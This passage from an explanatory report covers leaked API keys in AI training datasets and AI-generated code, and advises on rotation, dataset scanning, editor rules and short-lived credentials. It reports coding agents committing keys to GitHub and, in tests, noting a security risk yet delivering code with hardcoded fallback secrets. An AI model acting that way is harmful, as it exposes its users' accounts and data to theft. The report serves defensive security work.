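The arithmetic is right, but the true total could be lower. The $100 is the most an account may spend, and a live key doesn't prove that the account can spend anything. A key can pass an identity test even if its account has no payment details or no credit left. Two keys may also belong to the same account and share its limit. A thief could take the full amount only if the owners paid the bills for a year without noticing.

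The real figure could also be much higher. Ayrey found that 160 of the OpenAI keys belonged to organisations, which often have higher spending limits, and OpenAI's top tier allows $50,000 a month. A thief who spent that much through one account every month would cost its owner $600,000 a year. The estimate also leaves out the other 10,728 keys to AI services, including 1,429 for Google's Gemini and 667 for DeepSeek. Truffle Security never used the keys to run a model, so Ayrey doesn't know how much any of the accounts could spend.

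## What developers, AI companies and service providers are advised to do

Ayrey's main advice is to rotate every leaked key, however it got out. Most of the advice on keeping keys out of code comes from his colleague Leon, who addressed it to developers and the companies that make their tools.

### Reviewing what the assistant writes

Leon tells developers to check generated code for insecure patterns, and admits that this is obvious. Ayrey also explains why security teams should examine AI-written code as closely as code written by people in *Avoiding vulnerabilities in AI code*, an a16z video interview with Joel de la Garza, according to the video's description.

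Reviewing code can catch a hardcoded key before the developer commits it. But OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit group for software security, warns that many developers let coding agents run with automatic approval. The agent can then edit files and publish code with almost no supervision. Leon recalls a demonstration video in which Devin, an agent marketed as an AI software engineer, committed API keys to GitHub within seconds.

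Glas, Nirschl and colleagues point out that novices who read AI-generated code may lack the skill or confidence to judge whether it is secure. Developers also wouldn't have found the keys that Lakera discovered in npm packages by reading the source code, because those keys were in a hidden settings file.

GitGuardian advises developers to keep secrets out of the files that connect agents to outside tools, tell Git to ignore those files, and run a scanner before publishing anything. A scanner can catch a key that a beginner would overlook, but only if someone runs it and it recognises that type of key. In early 2026 GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, and responded with an add-on that lets users ask the assistant whether their files are safe to publish. The add-on helps only users who think to ask.

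### Telling the assistant not to hardcode

Leon also suggests saving a standing instruction in a code editor such as Cursor or VS Code, which sends it to the model along with the developer's requests. Leon's sample describes the model as a security engineer with more than 30 years of experience and adds, "You never suggest hardcoded credentials or other insecure code patterns".

His rule leaves open what the model should do instead. A more specific one, written here as an illustration, might read:

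```
Never write a password, key or token into a file that Git tracks.
Read each one from an environment variable.
If the variable is missing, stop with an error. Never use a default value.
Before creating a file for these values, tell Git to ignore it.
```

The third line is there because agents wrote fallback secrets in the 2026 tests, and the fourth because beginners accidentally publish environment files.

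Leon doesn't report testing his rule. The closest evidence is the experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which asking for production-ready code made repeated flaws less common but didn't prevent them. So such an instruction probably helps, but it isn't reliable.

The larger problem is that the people who need the rule have no coding experience, and Leon expects they won't know how to add it. He says the advice is probably no use to someone who already knows not to hardcode credentials.

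### Rotating a key that has leaked

Ayrey tells developers to treat a key as burned, meaning no longer safe to use, if it has ever reached a public repository, a web page or a chatbot. This rule is cautious for chatbots, since most private chats presumably never become public. But the key's owner can't check who has read a chat or where it has been copied, and replacing one key is usually a small job.

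For the Larkpost key that the developer committed on Monday, the job would go like this:

1. She creates a second key on Larkpost's website.
2. She puts the new key into the environment variable on her laptop and on the server, and checks that emails still go out.
3. She revokes the old key at Larkpost.
4. She looks through Larkpost's records for requests that she didn't make.

If a thief is already using the leaked key, the developer should revoke it before installing its replacement, even though her program will fail in the meantime.

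Rotation works because Larkpost decides whether a key is valid. Once Larkpost cancels a key, it rejects every request made with any copy of that key. Deletion would have to remove every copy, because a thief needs only one. The Infura key from the ChatGPT conversation was in more than 10,000 places on Hugging Face alone, not counting any downloaded copies, but its owner could disable all of them with one change at Infura.

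Ayrey agrees that a copy of a revoked key is "just a harmless string", despite his remark about the Infura key's other copies. The same is true of a revoked key that a language model has memorised.

Hiding a leaked credential does not revoke it. GitGuardian scanned Docker registries (stores of ready-to-run software) left open to the public. About 18% of the registries went offline within weeks, but in several cases the credentials from them still worked.

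The fourth step matters because rotating a key can't undo what a thief has already done with it. The thief keeps any copied data and, if the key had administrator rights, may have used it to create a second key. Revoking the first key may not cancel the second.

### What makers of coding tools could change

Leon thought developers were unlikely to learn to ask for secure code, and he expected models to stop producing insecure code only later, if at all. His best hope for the short to medium term was that the tools would intervene, and he suggested two ways they could.

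One recommendation is a safer system prompt, the text that a tool sends to the model with each request, usually without the user seeing it. The prompt can include the same instruction as an editor rule, but it also reaches beginners who have never heard of hardcoding. When Leon tested VS Code, neither of its views sent such an instruction.

The other is to filter the model's answer before the user sees it. VS Code had already detected the hardcoded credential in Leon's test, and he asks why it didn't fix the code. A tool could return the flagged answer to the model, ask for a version that uses an environment variable, check the new version and show only that. This would take an extra request and a few seconds, and a simple filter might still pass a line that reads an environment variable but falls back on "supersecretkey". Leon adds that no prompt or filter can stop a developer from committing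 insecure code she hasn't reviewed.

The evidence that the tools have improved since then is indirect. GitGuardian writes that assistants such as Claude Code strengthen their security guardrails in monthly updates, but it doesn't describe the changes, and its figures don't show whether they caused the fall in Claude Code's leak rate in late 2025. Whatever the toolmakers changed, agents tested in 2026 still wrote fallback secrets into code.

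### Scanning and cleaning training data

Ayrey asks dataset authors to scan their datasets for credentials before publishing them, and AI companies to scan public datasets before training on them. The first scan stops a key from spreading into other people's datasets. The Infura key spread from WildChat to more than a thousand other datasets, which WildChat's creators could have prevented by catching it before publication. The second scan keeps the model from memorising a live key but does not remove the public copies.

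Ayrey calls scanning before publication the cheapest step in the process, and his own costs support this. He writes that the whole Hugging Face scan cost less than one top-tier AI account can spend in a month. The highest monthly limit he mentions is $200,000, so scanning the 815,000 datasets cost under 25 cents each on average. Very large datasets would cost much more to scan, but their authors also tend to have more money.

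Leon makes an exception that Ayrey's advice doesn't mention. In his 2025 study he wrote that Common Crawl "should not be tasked with redacting secrets", because its purpose is to give researchers a free record of the public web. Truffle Security's study depended on that record. Removing a key from the archive would also leave it on the original web page. But if Common Crawl doesn't remove the keys, everyone who builds a training corpus from it has to, and many won't. The exception therefore makes Ayrey's second scan more important for training data.

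Neither scan would do much about hardcoding if it removed only the live keys, since dead keys and placeholders teach the same habit. The Larkpost line shows what a cleaner would have to change:

```python
# as the developer published it
mail_key = "lark_4tR9wQ2mZx7Bv1Kp8sYd"

# after removing the key
mail_key = "REMOVED"

# after rewriting the line
mail_key = os.environ["MAIL_KEY"]
```

The second version protects the developer, but only the third gives a model a safe example, because a model trained on the second still learns to put a quoted string after `mail_key =`.

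Leon suggested in 2024 that one model could remove insecure coding practices from another's training data. This would also deal with dead keys and placeholders, but he thought retraining the newest models on cleaner data was still far off. The sandbox filter that Ayrey reportedly described in his BSidesSF talk could also throw out many of the rewritten samples.

### Training models to avoid the habit

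Companies can also correct a model after it has learned from the raw data. Leon mentions Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic. In its first stage, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written list of principles and rewrites it. The company then trains the model on the rewritten answers. If the list included a principle against hardcoding credentials, the model would rewrite the unsafe Slack answer to read the token from an environment variable, and the company would train it on that version.

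Ayrey discussed the same subject in February 2025, at least nine months before his podcast episode about agents. According to the summary of *What DeepSeek Means for Cybersecurity* (Long, Ayrey and colleagues, 2025), he traced many of the problems with AI-written code to how companies had trained the models and aligned them for security. The chapter titles of the a16z video include data curation, reinforcement learning, Constitutional AI and a "buddy system" of AI and human reviews, but they don't show which remedy he preferred.

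Such training would have to change the code models deliver as well as their ability to recognise risks, because the agents Deng and colleagues tested sometimes noted a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the makers of the best-known chatbots follow any of this advice, because their training data is private.

### Telling the owners of 221,303 keys

A researcher who finds a live key normally tells the owner, who then revokes it. This doesn't work for hundreds of thousands of keys. Ayrey writes that emailing every owner isn't realistic, and that most of them don't know what a training dataset is.

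Leon had the same difficulty with the nearly 12,000 keys from Common Crawl. Many of the website owners hadn't built their own sites and would first have needed an explanation of what a secret was. Mail providers might also have treated so many messages as spam. He contacted the companies that had issued the most keys instead, and together they revoked or rotated several thousand of them.

Ayrey did the same in 2026. Truffle Security directly warned the owners and providers affected by the most serious leaks, and asked the services with the most affected customers to revoke keys in bulk. He doesn't say how many keys they have revoked. He wants more services to let researchers submit leaked keys in large batches because, he writes, nobody can act on his list otherwise.

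Google, Amazon and the email service Mailgun could between them cancel 17,554 of the keys in Ayrey's study (8,557 Google Cloud, 3,343 AWS and 5,654 Mailgun). That would replace thousands of emails with three conversations, but it would cover only about 8% of the total. Cancelling the rest would require help from many more companies.

Hugging Face already offers what Ayrey asks for. By August 2026, its *User access tokens* described a web address where anyone can send leaked Hugging Face tokens, many at a time and without logging in. Hugging Face cancels each valid token immediately and emails its owner. The sender must have the full token, so only people who could already have used it can cancel it. The reply is the same whether or not a token exists, so a thief can't use the service to test stolen tokens. Anyone with Ayrey's list could use the service to cancel all 787 live Hugging Face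 tokens on it.

Immediately revoking a key breaks every program that relies on it. Ayrey found that some of the Google keys belonged to projects that appeared to involve healthcare or payments. Google might reasonably warn those customers before revoking their keys, but a thief could use the keys during the delay.

### Why alerts are not enough

According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the company also scans uploads with TruffleHog and emails the user if it finds a secret that still works. Users can switch these emails off, and Ayrey asks dataset authors to leave them on. For organisations on its Enterprise plan, Hugging Face automatically revokes any of its own tokens that appear in a public repository. This revocation doesn't cover other companies' keys or people on cheaper plans.

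Ayrey says the alerts fall short because many recipients don't act on them. His own findings suggest a more basic reason, which is that the alerts go to the wrong people. The email goes to the person who uploads the dataset, but every cloud and database key that Truffle Security could trace belonged to somebody else. A researcher who uploads code from The Stack can delete a stranger's AWS key from her copy but can't revoke it, so the alert would have to reach the key's owner or Amazon to get it revoked.

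Leaked secrets often keep working even after the right person is alerted. GitGuardian emails developers when it finds a secret in a public commit, and it sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. In January 2026 it retested secrets that had worked when it found them. GitGuardian reports that 77% of those from 2025 still worked, as did 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. A test in January 2025 had found nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets still working, though the 64% figure is sometimes given as the 2025 result.

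If the years are comparable, most owners who don't revoke a key within the first year never do. GitGuardian counts every key that stopped working as rotated. Some may have stopped because a customer closed an account, so the share of owners who acted could be even lower.

GitGuardian says teams don't replace leaked keys because they are afraid of breaking something. The Larkpost developer has to replace her key in two places. But a company may have the same key in several repositories, in its build system and in software it has already shipped, with no list of all the places. If it misses one when replacing the key, part of its service goes down.

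Blocking a secret before publication avoids all of this. GitGuardian credits GitHub's Push Protection feature with helping to keep the number of secrets per repository stable. But protection takes time to cover new services. GitGuardian gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, whose keys it found 113,000 times in 2025.

### Credentials that expire by themselves

Some security specialists think these measures miss the underlying problem, which is that a program gets access because it holds a secret, so anyone who copies the secret gets the same access. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Dynamic Ephemeral Credentials* calls scanning, rotation schedules and secure stores for secrets worthy efforts that "treat symptoms". The alternative is for the program to prove what it is each time and receive a credential that soon expires.

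Hugging Face offers a version of this for developers whose software publishes models or datasets automatically:

1. The developer tells Hugging Face which project on GitHub may publish to her account.
2. When the publishing job starts, GitHub issues it a signed statement that identifies the project.
3. The job sends the statement to Hugging Face, which checks the signature and the project.
4. Hugging Face returns a token that works for a short time.

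The developer has no permanent Hugging Face token, so an assistant can't hardcode one and she can't paste one into a chat. If the temporary token ends up in a log, and the log in a dataset, the token will almost certainly have expired before anyone finds it. Ayrey's scan counted only keys that still worked after they had leaked and spread into a dataset, so nearly all of them must have been long-lived, and short-lived credentials would have prevented most of that problem.

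They offer less protection against an attacker who is already on the machine. NHI Management Group warns that such an attacker can take the token from memory or a temporary file, and that an automated attack needs only a few minutes. The method also works only if the service supports it and a trusted system can confirm the program's identity. A beginner who wants to send a Slack message from her laptop may have neither.

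Larger companies have made the change. *I Can OIDC You Clearly Now* (Lane and Sotirakis, 2024) described how Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced the fixed credentials in its automated builds with short-lived access to cloud services. Lane and Sotirakis also promised to describe "a security hiccup" along the way.

Ayrey is not known to have said whether he prefers short-lived credentials to better scanning. His Hugging Face study doesn't recommend them. He says there that rotation is the only fix, but he is referring to keys that have already leaked, so this doesn't rule out short-lived credentials. An advertisement in tl;dr sec for a webinar with Leon calls long-lived AWS keys "a major security liability", which suggests that Truffle Security doesn't object to short-lived ones.

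Both sides have a commercial interest. Aembit, which questions whether programs need long-lived secrets, sells a system that replaces them, while Truffle Security sells scanning and help with cleaning up afterwards. GitGuardian's 2026 report calls long-lived credentials the root cause and recommends getting rid of them, which is more telling because GitGuardian also sells a scanner. The two approaches also suit different keys. A developer starting a project can often choose credentials that expire, but the only remedy for a permanent key already in a public dataset is to revoke it.
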